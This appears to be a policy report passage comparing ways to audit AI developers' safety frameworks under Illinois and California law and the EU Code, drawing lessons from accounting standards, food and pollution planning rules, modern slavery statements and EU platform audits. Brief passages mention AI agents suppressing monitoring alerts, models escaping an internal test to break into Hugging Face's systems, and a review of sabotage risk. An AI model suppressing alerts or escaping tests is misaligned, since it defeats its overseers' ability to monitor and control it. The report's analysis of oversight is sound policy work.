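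In its voluntary policy of May 2025, Anthropic promised a roughly yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, which is close to the Illinois audit. METR did a different kind of review that autumn, examining Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against the company's interests. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument. Its review shows that an outsider can assess the reasoning behind a safety claim and publish disagreements with it, which section 10(d) does not require an Illinois auditor to do.

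## Whether these frameworks meet auditors' requirements for criteria

Accountants' professional rules require them to decide whether a set of criteria is suitable before they agree to check a company against it. A framework that meets SB 53 would pass only part of this test. The law sets the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer decides how precise and demanding its promises are. A framework that meets the Code would do better, mainly because the Code requires measurable risk tiers.

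These rules do not bind everyone who might audit an AI developer. Illinois requires audits to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, but the auditor does not have to be an accountant. The rules are still a good test for any auditor because they deal with a problem that also arises in AI audits, where the company under audit often helps choose the criteria.

### What makes criteria suitable

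The main international standard is ISAE 3000 (*Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) revised in 2013. It lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. American rules list four, which appear in *AT Section 101* of the PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of US public companies, and in similar words in the standards of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body.

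| ISAE 3000 | What it requires | Closest American attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results help the intended users make decisions | Relevance |
| Completeness | The results omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | Completeness |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Measurability |
| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | Objectivity |
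| Understandability | The intended users can understand the results | None |

The "intended users" are the people the audit report is for. In Illinois, they presumably include state officials and the public, since both receive a version of the report.

Both sets of rules exclude vague criteria, though neither requires numerical ones. Under ISAE 3000, "vague descriptions of expectations" are not suitable criteria. Under the PCAOB's rules, competent people who use the same criterion should ordinarily get materially similar results, and an auditor should turn down the work if the criteria are too subjective for that. The same rule applies to a review, which gives less assurance than a full examination, so the auditor cannot avoid it by offering a review instead.

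*Introduction to Sustainability Examination and Review Engagements*, the first chapter of the AICPA's 2018 guide to auditing sustainability information, gives examples of claims that an auditor cannot examine as written. One is "we provide a safe working environment for all our employees." The company must first explain how it measures safety, in terms that allow a consistent answer. Likewise, an auditor cannot examine a framework's promise of "rigorous" biology testing until the developer explains how it measures rigor.

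The AICPA proposed revisions to its general rules in February 2026. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, they would take effect in June 2029, so the first Illinois audits will probably follow the existing rules.

### How the rules treat criteria set by law

Under the international standard, an auditor may presume that criteria prescribed by law or regulation are suitable unless there are "indications to the contrary". The same presumption covers criteria from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process, if those criteria are relevant to what the users need to know.

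Criteria designed for one particular audit are not presumed suitable. They are unsuitable if they would lead to a misleading report, and the IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users, or whoever commissions the audit, to acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes.

Under the PCAOB's rules, criteria from groups of experts who follow due process, including public comment, "ordinarily should be considered suitable". If the criteria come from the client or the party under examination, the auditor has to test them against the four attributes. The rules contain no presumption that criteria set by law are suitable.

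Criteria can be suitable even if the company helped choose them. The PCAOB gives the example of an audit of customer satisfaction. One company might measure satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, and another by how many customers bought again within three months. Both measures could be suitable, although their results might differ.

There is a good case for treating the EU Code favourably under both sets of rules, although it is not a law. The European Commission says independent experts developed it in a process with many stakeholders. More than a thousand stakeholders commented over several rounds, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos, who also gave feedback on the drafts. This case applies to the measures in the Code, such as the requirement for measurable tiers,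 but does not obviously extend to the tiers themselves, which each signatory writes without any public process.

### Does the presumption cover a developer's thresholds?

The legislature wrote the Act's list of ten subjects, so the presumption in ISAE 3000 clearly applies when an Illinois auditor checks a framework against the list. But the auditor also checks the developer's conduct against the framework, which the developer wrote. If the framework bars the release of any model that scores above 60% on a biology test, that limit is also a criterion.

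There is a serious argument that the presumption covers the 60% limit too. The Act requires the developer to comply with its framework and the auditor to report on compliance with the Act, so the legislature has prescribed the framework as a criterion, whatever its contents. Legislators could have set thresholds but chose to leave them to developers. An auditor who rejected the limit because the developer wrote it would be overruling that decision. Under ISAE 3000, it also matters whether the intended users helped to select the criteria, and an elected legislature can reasonably claim to have acted for the public.

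The opposing argument depends on the word "prescribe". The Act prescribes that a developer describe its approach to thresholds, but it doesn't prescribe any threshold. One developer could choose 60%, another 90%, and a third no number at all, and all three could comply with the same sentence of the statute. Presuming that a legislature's criteria are suitable is reasonable because somebody other than the audited company has considered them, but nobody outside the developer has to consider its number. If the presumption covered that number, a developer could raise its limit from 60% to 80% and the auditor would have to presume the new limit suitable too.

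The second argument is stronger. The first shows that the auditor has to apply the developer's thresholds, but that requirement does not make them good criteria. An auditor can apply the 60% limit because the Act requires it and state in the report that the developer chose it. The PCAOB's rules lead to the same result more directly, since they require the auditor to test any criteria that the audited party developed.

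The choice between these arguments makes little difference for vague thresholds. The presumption does not hold if there are indications to the contrary, and an auditor who cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold has a very clear indication. The choice matters for a threshold that is precise but lax. An auditor can accept a 90% limit without comment if the presumption covers it, but otherwise has to ask whether the limit is neutral and whether a conclusion based on it would mislead people.

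### Relevance and completeness

The state laws help most with completeness. A developer cannot choose to omit cybersecurity or internal use, and an auditor can check the framework against the ten required subjects in an afternoon. The list does much less to ensure that each subject is covered completely, since a framework need not even state a threshold.

The Code goes further on both points. It specifies four risks that every signatory must address and requires tiers and a safety margin for each. An auditor would still need the Model Report as well as the framework, because only the report has to state the signatory's Security Goal.

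Whether the criteria are relevant depends on who will use the results. An attorney general deciding whether to sue needs to know whether the developer broke its framework, and for that purpose even a very lax promise is relevant. A hospital deciding whether to give a model access to its network needs to know how dangerous the model is, and a finding that the developer kept a lax promise would hardly help. Under ISAE 3000, criteria that suit a regulator "may not be suitable for a broader group of users".

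This is awkward for Illinois, where one report has to serve both. The Code's criteria are more relevant to the hospital, because a signatory must explain why its tiers keep risk acceptable and base its release decision on them.

### Reliability

SB 53 leaves the reliability of the criteria almost entirely to the developer. ICAEW, a British institute of accountants, describes reliability as consistent evaluation by "similarly qualified practitioners", which means that two competent auditors should agree. They would agree on whether a developer held a review meeting before a release, but they might well disagree on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, a word that SB 53 lets the developer use without defining it. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave for setting thresholds suggest that most published frameworks would have difficulty meeting the reliability requirement.

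The threat of penalties probably makes this worse, since a developer that writes a precise promise is easier to sue.

The Code improves reliability in two ways. It requires tiers to be measurable, and its glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets a quality standard for tests of models. A rigorous test must be reproducible, meaning that other researchers who use the same inputs, code and conditions should get consistent results. It must also have "external validity", meaning that its results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. If a company reported that 58% of novices succeeded with its model's help, an auditor could, under the Code, ask for the test materials and scoring rules and have another laboratory repeat the scoring.

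Some of the Code's criteria would still give inconsistent results, including the requirement for an "appropriate" safety margin. Signatories may also express risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", so two auditors could agree on every test score but disagree on whether the risk was moderate.

### Understandability and access to the criteria

Auditors' rules separately require that readers have access to the criteria, because readers cannot make sense of a conclusion that a company met its limit without knowing the limit. SB 53 does well on this requirement because it makes developers publish their frameworks. New York's "in detail" wording may make frameworks easier to understand.

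Redactions are harder to reconcile with the accountants' rules. If a developer removes the biology threshold from its published framework to protect public safety, the Illinois auditor can still read the threshold and check whether the developer kept to it, but the public cannot. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor should restrict a report to people who have access to the criteria, but the Illinois Act requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report. ISAE 3000 is easier to follow because it calls for a statement alerting readers to the limited access. An Illinois auditor could write that the developer kept to its biology threshold and note that the public cannot see that threshold.

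The problem is larger under the Code because the public may get only a summary of the framework. An audit against the full text would be much more useful to the AI Office, which has that text, than to anyone else.

Readers can also lose access to the criteria when a developer revises its framework. The AICPA's guide warns that criteria posted on a company's website have to stay there for as long as the auditor's report does. An audit covering 2028 might use version 1 of a framework and be published in 2029, when the developer's website shows version 3. The auditor should therefore attach version 1 to the report or have the developer agree to keep it online.

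### Neutrality

Criteria are biased if somebody has chosen them to make the results look better than they should. The state laws prevent a developer from writing its framework only about the subjects it handles well, but they allow at least three other kinds of bias.

The simplest way for a developer to make its framework easy to meet is to set a lenient limit. For example, if its models score around 55% on a biology test, it could set its threshold at 90% and expect to stay below it for some time.

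A less obvious method is to choose a convenient test. Suppose a developer has three biology tests, and its newest model scores 35%, 55% and 80% on them. If its framework sets a limit of 60% and names only the first test, the model passes easily. When a company chooses among alternatives like this, the AICPA's guide advises auditors to consider whether the choice shows bias and whether it is consistent with the year before. An auditor should therefore ask which tests the developer considered and left out. SB 53 does not require the framework to list them.

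The third method is to change a limit after seeing the result, which SB 53 permits if the developer publishes the change and a justification.

Whether a lenient threshold makes an audit biased depends on what the auditor's report claims. For the developer with the 90% limit, an auditor could fairly report that "the developer stayed below its own limit of 90%", and readers who dislike the limit can say so. It would be biased to report that "the developer manages catastrophic risk effectively", because the developer chose a limit that guaranteed a good result. ISAE 3000 requires neutrality only "as appropriate in the engagement circumstances", so it can allow the first statement, but the auditor has to keep the conclusion narrow and show readers the limit.

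The Code reduces some of this bias. A signatory's tests must be at least state of the art, and its Model Report must include all results relevant to understanding the risk. The AI Office would therefore see the 80% score and could ask why the framework relied on the test with the lowest score. Papadatos also values the Code's requirement that companies define their tiers in advance, because otherwise companies would decide which capabilities are unacceptable around the time of release, when commercial pressure is greatest.

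But a signatory still sets its own limit, as AI Frontiers' commentary acknowledges, and it can often guess what its next model will score. Committing to a limit early protects less when the company already has a good forecast, and the Code requires signatories to make forecasts.

### Two developers with the same test result

Alder and Birch are hypothetical developers in Illinois. Each tests a new model by having 100 novices try to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure with its help. In both tests, 58 novices succeed.

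| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in the framework | If more than 50 novices succeed, no release until safeguards block at least 95% of dangerous requests | "Appropriate safeguards" for any model that gives novices "meaningful help" |
| What the company did | Released the model with safeguards that block 91% | Decided that the help was not meaningful, and released the model with safeguards that block 40% |
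| Dangerous requests that get through, out of 1,000 | 90 | 600 |
| Likely audit finding | A material deviation | Compliance, or no conclusion about the threshold |

Alder's auditor can easily identify a deviation, because the result was above 50, the safeguards fell four points short, and the company released the model anyway. The auditor has to describe the deviation in a report that Alder must publish, and the Attorney General could use the report to seek a penalty.

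Birch's auditor finds minutes of a meeting where the safety team discussed the result. The team reasoned that the help was not "meaningful" because textbooks already describe most of the procedure. A lenient auditor would report that Birch followed its framework, although nearly seven times as many dangerous requests get past its safeguards.

A stricter auditor would apply the rule against vague criteria, because Birch's framework gives no way to tell whether 58 successes count as meaningful help, and another auditor could easily reach the opposite answer. The auditor could still report on the rest of the framework, since ISAE 3000 permits examining only those aspects of a subject that have suitable criteria, though the report may need to explain that it doesn't cover the whole. If Birch made 40 promises and 12 are too vague to check, the auditor could give a conclusion on the other 28 and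 list the 12.

That list might be the most useful page of the report, but it is unclear whether such a report would satisfy the Illinois Act, which calls for a conclusion on whether the developer substantially complied with the whole section. An auditor who wants to keep Birch as a client also has a reason to find a way to call the 12 promises checkable.

Birch could avoid this problem with a small change of wording. Its framework could promise appropriate safeguards "if our safety team judges that the model gives novices meaningful help". An auditor could reliably check whether the team made that judgement. The minutes show that it did not, so Birch would have complied. Alternatively, Birch could promise safeguards if more than 90 novices succeed. This is as measurable as Alder's promise, and 58 is well below the threshold of 90.

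Both versions would result in a clean report without making the model any safer. The rule against vague criteria would therefore rule out a carelessly drafted framework, but not one that reserves the decision for the developer's own staff or sets a very high number.

The Code would close the first of these loopholes, because a tier that depends on whether Birch's staff consider the help meaningful is not measurable in any ordinary sense. The second would remain partly open. With a safety margin of ten points, Birch's result rises from 58 to 68, still far below 90. Birch would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk would be acceptable even if 80 out of 100 novices could plan the procedure, which would be hard to do convincingly. An auditor could report that the explanation is weak, but neither the auditor nor the AI Office has an official limit to substitute for Birch's.

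### What a clean report would mean

Some people, including Homewood and colleagues, think checking whether companies keep their promises is valuable in itself. Alder's framework shows why this is plausible. If auditors confirm every year that Alder holds back models above its limit, biologists can concentrate on whether 50 is the right limit instead of guessing whether Alder observes it. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records might also have settled much of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

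Auditing a developer against its own framework works only if the framework's commitments are public and precise. If an auditor issued a clean report on Birch's original framework, biologists could argue only about the word "meaningful".

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project is more sceptical about SB 53, the law behind these promises, and told Nolan that it sets a low "floor". If he is right, a clean report is weak evidence that a company's models are safe, because the company could have made promises that were easy to keep. A bad report would also be worse than it looks, because the company would have broken promises it wrote itself.

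Alder is a partial exception. It failed because it promised a lot, and its model is still better protected than Birch's. A bad report shows that a company's promises are unreliable, but not that its models are more dangerous than those of a competitor with a clean report. Readers who compare only the conclusions would choose the wrong company, and developers would learn to promise less. An auditor can reduce this risk by printing each important promise next to the finding about it.

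The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter believe it offers more. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they call it "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards. When the European Commission published the third draft, it reported that they had stressed the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility. The resulting standard is the state of the art, which the developer does not write and an auditor can compare a framework with. If Birch had used a test that most experts considered obsolete, an auditor applying the Code could report this as a failure even if Birch's framework named that test.

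The standard therefore brings a compliance audit closer to an adequacy assessment, though more for test methods than for how much risk to accept. Applying it also requires somebody to track the state of the art. The experts recommended that the AI Office publish continuing guidance on how to comply, expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and set up a team to follow developments at the frontier. Without such guidance, an auditor who wanted to call a test obsolete would have to rely on their own judgement against that of the company's specialists.

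American accountants have dealt with a similar problem. A group of defence contractors committed to six principles of business ethics and answered a yearly questionnaire about their ethics programmes. The PCAOB's *AT Section 9101* explains how an accountant should examine the answers. The accountant checks that the policies behind each answer existed and operated during the year, but not whether they made employees behave ethically or whether the company obeyed procurement law. The accountant's report must state this limit.

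An AI auditor could do the same with a sentence such as "We express no opinion on whether this framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low." The Illinois Act neither requires nor prohibits such a sentence. Including it would make it harder for a developer to advertise a clean report as proof of safety, and a developer that did so anyway might break the Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

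The rules for defence contractors also show how far an auditor can go within a compliance audit. In one of the sample reports, a company says it has an appropriate way of telling employees what happened after they reported a violation. It mainly hands out newspaper articles and press releases about violations it has reported to the government. The accountant rejects this answer because employees would learn nothing about cases the company did not have to report.

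The accountant did not need an official standard for ethics programmes to reach that finding, because the method plainly could not do what the company said it did. An Illinois auditor could apply the same reasoning to the ninth of the ten subjects, the internal practices that *ensure* staff carry out the framework. If the only practice is a yearly email reminding staff that the framework exists, the auditor could conclude that it does not ensure they carry it out. The reasoning would not help with Birch's limit of 90 novices, because that limit does what Birch says it does.

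## Results of other laws that prescribe the contents of self-written plans

Long before AI, legislatures required companies in industries from meat processing to chemicals to write their own safety plans. The most encouraging evidence comes from US pollution laws, under which factories cut their toxic releases. The record is weaker for Australian modern slavery statements and EU audits of online platforms, where outcomes are much harder to count.

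### When it makes sense to require a plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) names this approach and distinguishes it from two more familiar kinds of rule. A rule for a meat plant could require a particular oven, or it could limit the bacteria in the finished meat. A management-based rule requires the plant to work out where its meat could become contaminated and write down how it will prevent that.

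They see the strongest case for such rules when the government cannot cheaply measure the outcome it cares about, which makes a limit on results impractical, and companies also differ too much, or their technology changes too fast, for one technical rule to suit them all.

Frontier AI meets both conditions fairly well. Nobody can count the catastrophes that a framework has prevented. The leading developers build similar products, but the sector is not uniform enough to favour a common technical rule, because Coglianese and Lazer treat a sector as uniform only if its technology is also stable, and AI models change within months.

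This is a good argument for choosing this type of law, but it doesn't show that the law will work. Companies also need a reason to plan seriously and then do what they planned. If a good plan would pay for itself, the law may only have to make the company write one. If safety costs the company more than it gains, the regulator has to check both the plan and how the company carries it out. Coglianese and Lazer think this second situation is probably the most common. They warn that if the regulator cannot evaluate the planning, it will probably get plans that "minimize the firms' costs".

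SB 53 requires developers to write a framework and follow it, but gives California's Attorney General little basis for rejecting a weak one. The duty to follow a plan can make the plan worse, because a company that must fix every hazard it lists has a reason to leave out those that are expensive to fix. Penalties already give developers a similar reason to keep their commitments vague.

### Food inspectors who could not judge the plans

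The US Department of Agriculture issued management-based rules for meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant identifies its hazards, chooses the points in its process where it can control them, sets a limit at each point, records whether it stays within the limit, and plans what to do if it doesn't. An AI framework with thresholds, tests and safeguards works in much the same way.

For example, a plant might decide that the centre of every sausage must reach 72°C. An inspector can check this in the temperature log. Judging whether 72°C is hot enough requires knowing about microbes, and many inspectors had spent their careers looking at and smelling carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff".

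The department had inspectors in every plant it oversaw, but Coglianese and Lazer report that a 2002 review by Congress's audit agency suggested the inspectors could evaluate only whether a plant followed its plan, not the plan's design. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

Fish processors had even less supervision. The Food and Drug Administration visited them once a year and examined one product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules began, most fish processors' plans still did not comply.

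An Illinois auditor could easily end up in the same position as the meat inspectors. Accountants would have long experience in the wrong subject, as the inspectors did. The number of documents should be less of a problem, since an AI regulator has only a few developers' frameworks to read, while the Department of Agriculture had plans from thousands of plants.

Food regulators can also test the product and reject a plan, powers that the US state AI laws do not provide. The department added limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its planning rules, though a court later found that the *Salmonella* standard exceeded the department's legal authority. American inspectors could find a plan inadequate after a plant had started using it, and Canada required fish processors to get their plans approved first.

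### Pollution plans that often paid for themselves

Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to study how they use them and plan how to use less. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan. The factory does not have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot read it.

This law is weaker on paper than SB 53, but about 80% of the factories in a 1997 survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, probably because wasted chemicals cost money. A factory tracing its solvents for the first time might find a leak worth fixing for the savings alone.

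Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found that manufacturing plants subject to state planning laws cut their toxic releases by more than plants in states without such laws.

Comparing states gives better evidence than surveying factories about what they remember doing, but states that pass planning laws may also have keener regulators or more worried residents, and either could reduce pollution without a plan. The factories also report their own pollution figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution planning, points out that closer monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. If inspectors start catching factories that under-report, recorded pollution can rise while real pollution falls. There was also little other research to compare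 the results with. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) described the empirical studies of such policies as "relatively few".

The finding probably also applies to safety measures that are easy to take once somebody notices the need for them. For example, a developer that has to describe how it protects its model weights might list everyone with access and find 300 people who don't need it. It could then revoke their access with almost no effort.

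The evidence from pollution plans is much less informative about expensive measures, such as withholding a model that would earn billions of dollars. A factory manager who reads the pollution plan may discover a saving, whereas an AI executive who reads the framework already knows that a delay will cost money. Pollution is also far easier to track than catastrophic risk. A factory can weigh its releases every year to see whether its plan is working, but a developer could follow a bad framework for ten years without a catastrophe and learn little about whether it was adequate.

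### Modern slavery statements in the UK and Australia

Modern slavery laws are the closest comparison for a list of required subjects. The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires large companies to publish a yearly statement, but only lists subjects that the statement "may include". A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. Australia's 2018 Act made its list mandatory.

*Broken Promises* (Dinshaw, Nolan and colleagues, 2022) checked how well 95 companies in Australia met the requirements in the second year of reporting. All bought from industries with a high risk of forced labour, such as garments from China and rubber gloves from Malaysia. Three scored zero because they had not submitted a statement.

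| What the statement must cover | Companies that covered it |
|---|---|
| Which company is reporting | 97% |
| Consultation with related companies | 78% |
| Risks of modern slavery in its operations and supply chains | 75% |
| Its structure, operations and supply chains | 71% |
| What it does to assess and address the risks | 67% |
| How it assesses whether those actions work | 60% |

Only 34% of the statements covered everything the law required, up from 23% the year before. The Australian government's own review found fewer omissions, with the share of statements missing required content falling from 41% to 28%, but it covered every statement, from thousands of companies in all industries.

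In the same group, 85% of companies described relevant internal policies and 83% reported training their staff, but only 33% showed some form of effective action against modern slavery. Among the companies that bought garments from China, 72% did not mention the risk of Uyghur forced labour, which had been in the news for years. The researchers also traced 532 promises from the first year's statements and found that companies had not fulfilled 56% of them.

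These figures show that companies can ignore a mandatory list when nobody enforces it. At the time, Australia had no penalties for a missing or incomplete statement and no regulator to monitor compliance. The figures can't show how much difference it makes to write "must" in a statute where the UK wrote "may", because Australia's list was mandatory from the start and Dinshaw and colleagues had no comparison group of companies with an optional list. The list didn't change between the two years, so practice or public criticism may explain the improvement.

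The researchers scored companies on what they wrote and did not visit any factories. The glove maker Ansell scored highest in its sector while former workers at one of its suppliers were suing it in the United States over alleged forced labour. No court had ruled on their claims when the study appeared.

California's law should lead to more complete coverage of the required subjects, because it applies to a few closely watched companies and each risks a penalty for leaving out a subject. It also requires developers to keep the promises in their frameworks, while Australia's law has no such requirement for promises in statements.

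Companies in the Australian study gave their best answers about who they were and their worst about how they knew whether their efforts worked. The nearest equivalent in SB 53 is the requirement to describe how a developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards. A penalty for omitting that subject gives a developer no reason to write about it well. When Australian companies took part in a survey and focus groups reported in *Australia's Modern Slavery Act*, all respondents wanted changes that would help victims instead of promoting "more cosmetic compliance".

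### Audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce their "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections. Under Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an independent auditor gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion on each platform's compliance, and adds recommendations unless the opinion is "positive". The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as a developer will in Illinois.

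Auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion in the reports published in 2025, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of these services itself. For the first year of audits, its figures imply 16 negative opinions out of 19, while Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18, which includes "qualified" opinions, in which an auditor is satisfied apart from stated exceptions.

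The picture is much milder for individual duties, and it varies with how precise the duty is:

| Duty, in the 2025 reports | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors could easily check whether a platform had kept its documents. They rarely failed a platform on the broad duties, but they gave fewer than a third of platforms an unqualified pass. KPMG attributes the auditors' many comments to how broadly and subjectively these duties can be interpreted, and calls for more guidance.

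An auditor needs a benchmark to reach a conclusion on a broad duty. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that the accounting firm EY mostly copied the law's wording as the "audit criteria" in its report on Facebook, adding definitions where Facebook's management had supplied them. EY's contract stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

Facebook had therefore defined some of the terms used in its own audit. The Act requires platforms to tell users the outcome of a complaint "without undue delay", which Facebook took to mean within 72 hours. Facebook must also suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, which it defined as at least seven violations in a year. Holznagel considered this threshold surprisingly lenient, and found no case in which EY told Facebook that any of its definitions was inadequate.

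The audit rules make it easy for auditors to avoid confronting a platform over its benchmark. According to the text on Eurlexa, an auditor can remark on the benchmark and still give a "positive with comments" opinion. For example, if a benchmark allows seven violations and the auditor thinks that is too many, the auditor can say so and still pass the platform.

Holznagel argues that auditors have to interpret the law themselves, since otherwise they check compliance with the company's interpretation of it. That is right for the Digital Services Act, which sets the duty itself. The argument is harder to apply to SB 53, because the statute lets the developer set the threshold and an auditor often has no stricter legal meaning to find. An AI auditor would have more room for independent judgment under the EU Code, which requires state-of-the-art tests regardless of what the signatory's framework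 promises.

### Why researchers distrust the platform audits

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-year audit reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure when they examined systemic risk. For example, at least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to carry out the extra risk assessment that platforms must do before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact". None of the three said that a particular feature had needed an assessment, which would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

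FTI Consulting gave X, formerly Twitter, the only negative conclusions on systemic risk that year, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired a different auditor, BDO, for the following year. BDO gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was investigating. BDO's industry group had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen.

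Albert treats the switch as a sign that platforms can shop for a lenient auditor. X may have had other reasons, and EU rules for some other audits require companies to change auditors periodically. But as a result of the switch, X's audit contained the least information about the duties X was most suspected of breaching. The same could happen in Illinois, where a developer may also replace its auditor. If a state were investigating a developer's internal testing, as California is investigating OpenAI's, a cautious auditor might decline to judge that part of the framework. This would be harder to justify under the Illinois Act, which requires a conclusion on compliance, but Article 37 doesn't expressly allow auditors to skip duties either.

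*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found that the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok also lacked technical depth. Auditors examined the same duties in inconsistent ways and rarely tested how the algorithms behaved. They followed ISAE 3000, which an AI auditor might also use. This standard allows auditors to rerun a procedure themselves, but its methods come from checking financial records, which change much less than an algorithm that responds to its users.

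A platform's account of its own algorithm can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. They propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows those users.

AI auditors face a worse version of this problem, since agents like those OpenAI used internally can suppress monitoring alerts. An auditor who sampled the recorded alerts could find that staff had reviewed every one on time and would still miss any that an agent had suppressed. To detect suppression, the auditor would have to trigger some alerts deliberately and check whether they arrived.

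Negative audit opinions on individual duties fell from 11% in the first year to 6%, but this is weak evidence that platforms became safer. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, compared the platforms' first two rounds of risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate. Negative opinions may have fallen because platforms learned what auditors want to see, or because they fixed narrower problems that the group did not examine.

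OpenAI will soon undergo these audits too. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. The audits will cover ChatGPT's duties under the Digital Services Act, not OpenAI's safety framework.

Auditors may get firmer benchmarks for some duties. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting children online, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now measure themselves against these guidelines. But Pornhub refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found that Pornhub had not complied with its duty to protect minors.

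FTI had reached the same conclusion the year before and had been willing to fail X without any such guidelines, so the choice of auditor clearly matters too. But a less confident firm could now cite the Commission when telling a client that the client's safeguards are inadequate. An Illinois auditor who thinks a developer's biology threshold is too high has no such official guidance to cite.

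## Proposals for standards set by government

An auditor who thinks a developer's biology threshold is too high would have a stronger case if a government had set a benchmark. Governments could do this by advising developers on how to write a framework or, more strictly, by deciding which models a company may release. California published plans for mandatory standards in November 2026, and members of Congress have proposed a federal regulator, but neither proposal was law by early December.

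### What an auditor could test under each approach

The hypothetical developer Birch illustrates how much difference each approach would make. Birch promised "appropriate safeguards" for any model that gives novices "meaningful help". It released a model that had helped 58 of 100 novices succeed, with safeguards that block only 40% of dangerous requests.

| What the government supplies | What Birch's auditor could test | Main cost |
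|---|---|---|
| Guidance on what an adequate description contains | Whether the framework names a test, a limit and a response | Low, but Birch can ignore guidance that isn't binding |
| A recognised technical standard | Whether Birch ran its test by the standard method | Years of drafting |
| A fixed threshold or safeguard | Whether 58 is over the official limit, and whether the safeguards block enough requests | The numbers may soon be out of date |
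| Power to reject a framework | Whether Birch followed the text that officials accepted | Officials who can judge every framework |
| Approval before release | Whether Birch released the model that officials approved, on their conditions | Officials who can judge every model, and delays |

Guidance could become binding in New York, where the new AI office can write regulations. If a regulation required a number for each threshold, Birch would have to replace "meaningful help" with one, but it could choose 90 novices out of 100 and leave its practices unchanged.

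A technical standard would cover how Birch runs the test, such as how much time the novices get and whether they use a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. Two laboratories that followed the standard should get similar results, though they could still disagree about how many successes are too many.

Suppose a regulator required safeguards that block 95% of dangerous requests once 50 novices succeed. Birch would clearly be in breach. But the limit would stop being useful once every new model passed it. Developers could also tune their safeguards to the official list of dangerous requests, and then a score of 95% would reveal little about how well the safeguards withstand a determined attacker.

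A regulator that can reject frameworks doesn't have to set one threshold for every developer. It could accept a limit of 50 novices from one developer and a different test from another, and send Birch's framework back. The auditor would then work from thresholds that someone outside the company had considered, which makes them more suitable as criteria. But officials without the right expertise might approve any framework with the required headings, and Birch could then cite that approval in its defence. American meat inspectors had a similar problem, since they could check whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was good.

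In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory safety vetting of frontier models before release, citing America's long history of regulating products before they go on sale. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems escaped from an internal test, so vetting only public releases would leave a large gap. Mandatory vetting would also give officials a lot of power over a few companies. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, wants any attempt to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and the possibility of a congressional override.

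### California's plans

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The agency was to consider requiring independent verification of developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Under that proposal, an independent verification organisation, which the state certifies to review AI models for safety risks, would have decided which standards were adequate.

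The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and proposes a larger role for the state. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards itself, and outsiders should verify that companies meet them.

| Subject | SB 53 | The recommendations |
|---|---|---|
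| Minimum standards | None for what a developer promises | A baseline set by the state |
| Outside checks | No audit | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury | A wider duty to report |
| Emergencies | No power to shut down a model | Verified shutdown procedures, and state power to order a shutdown |
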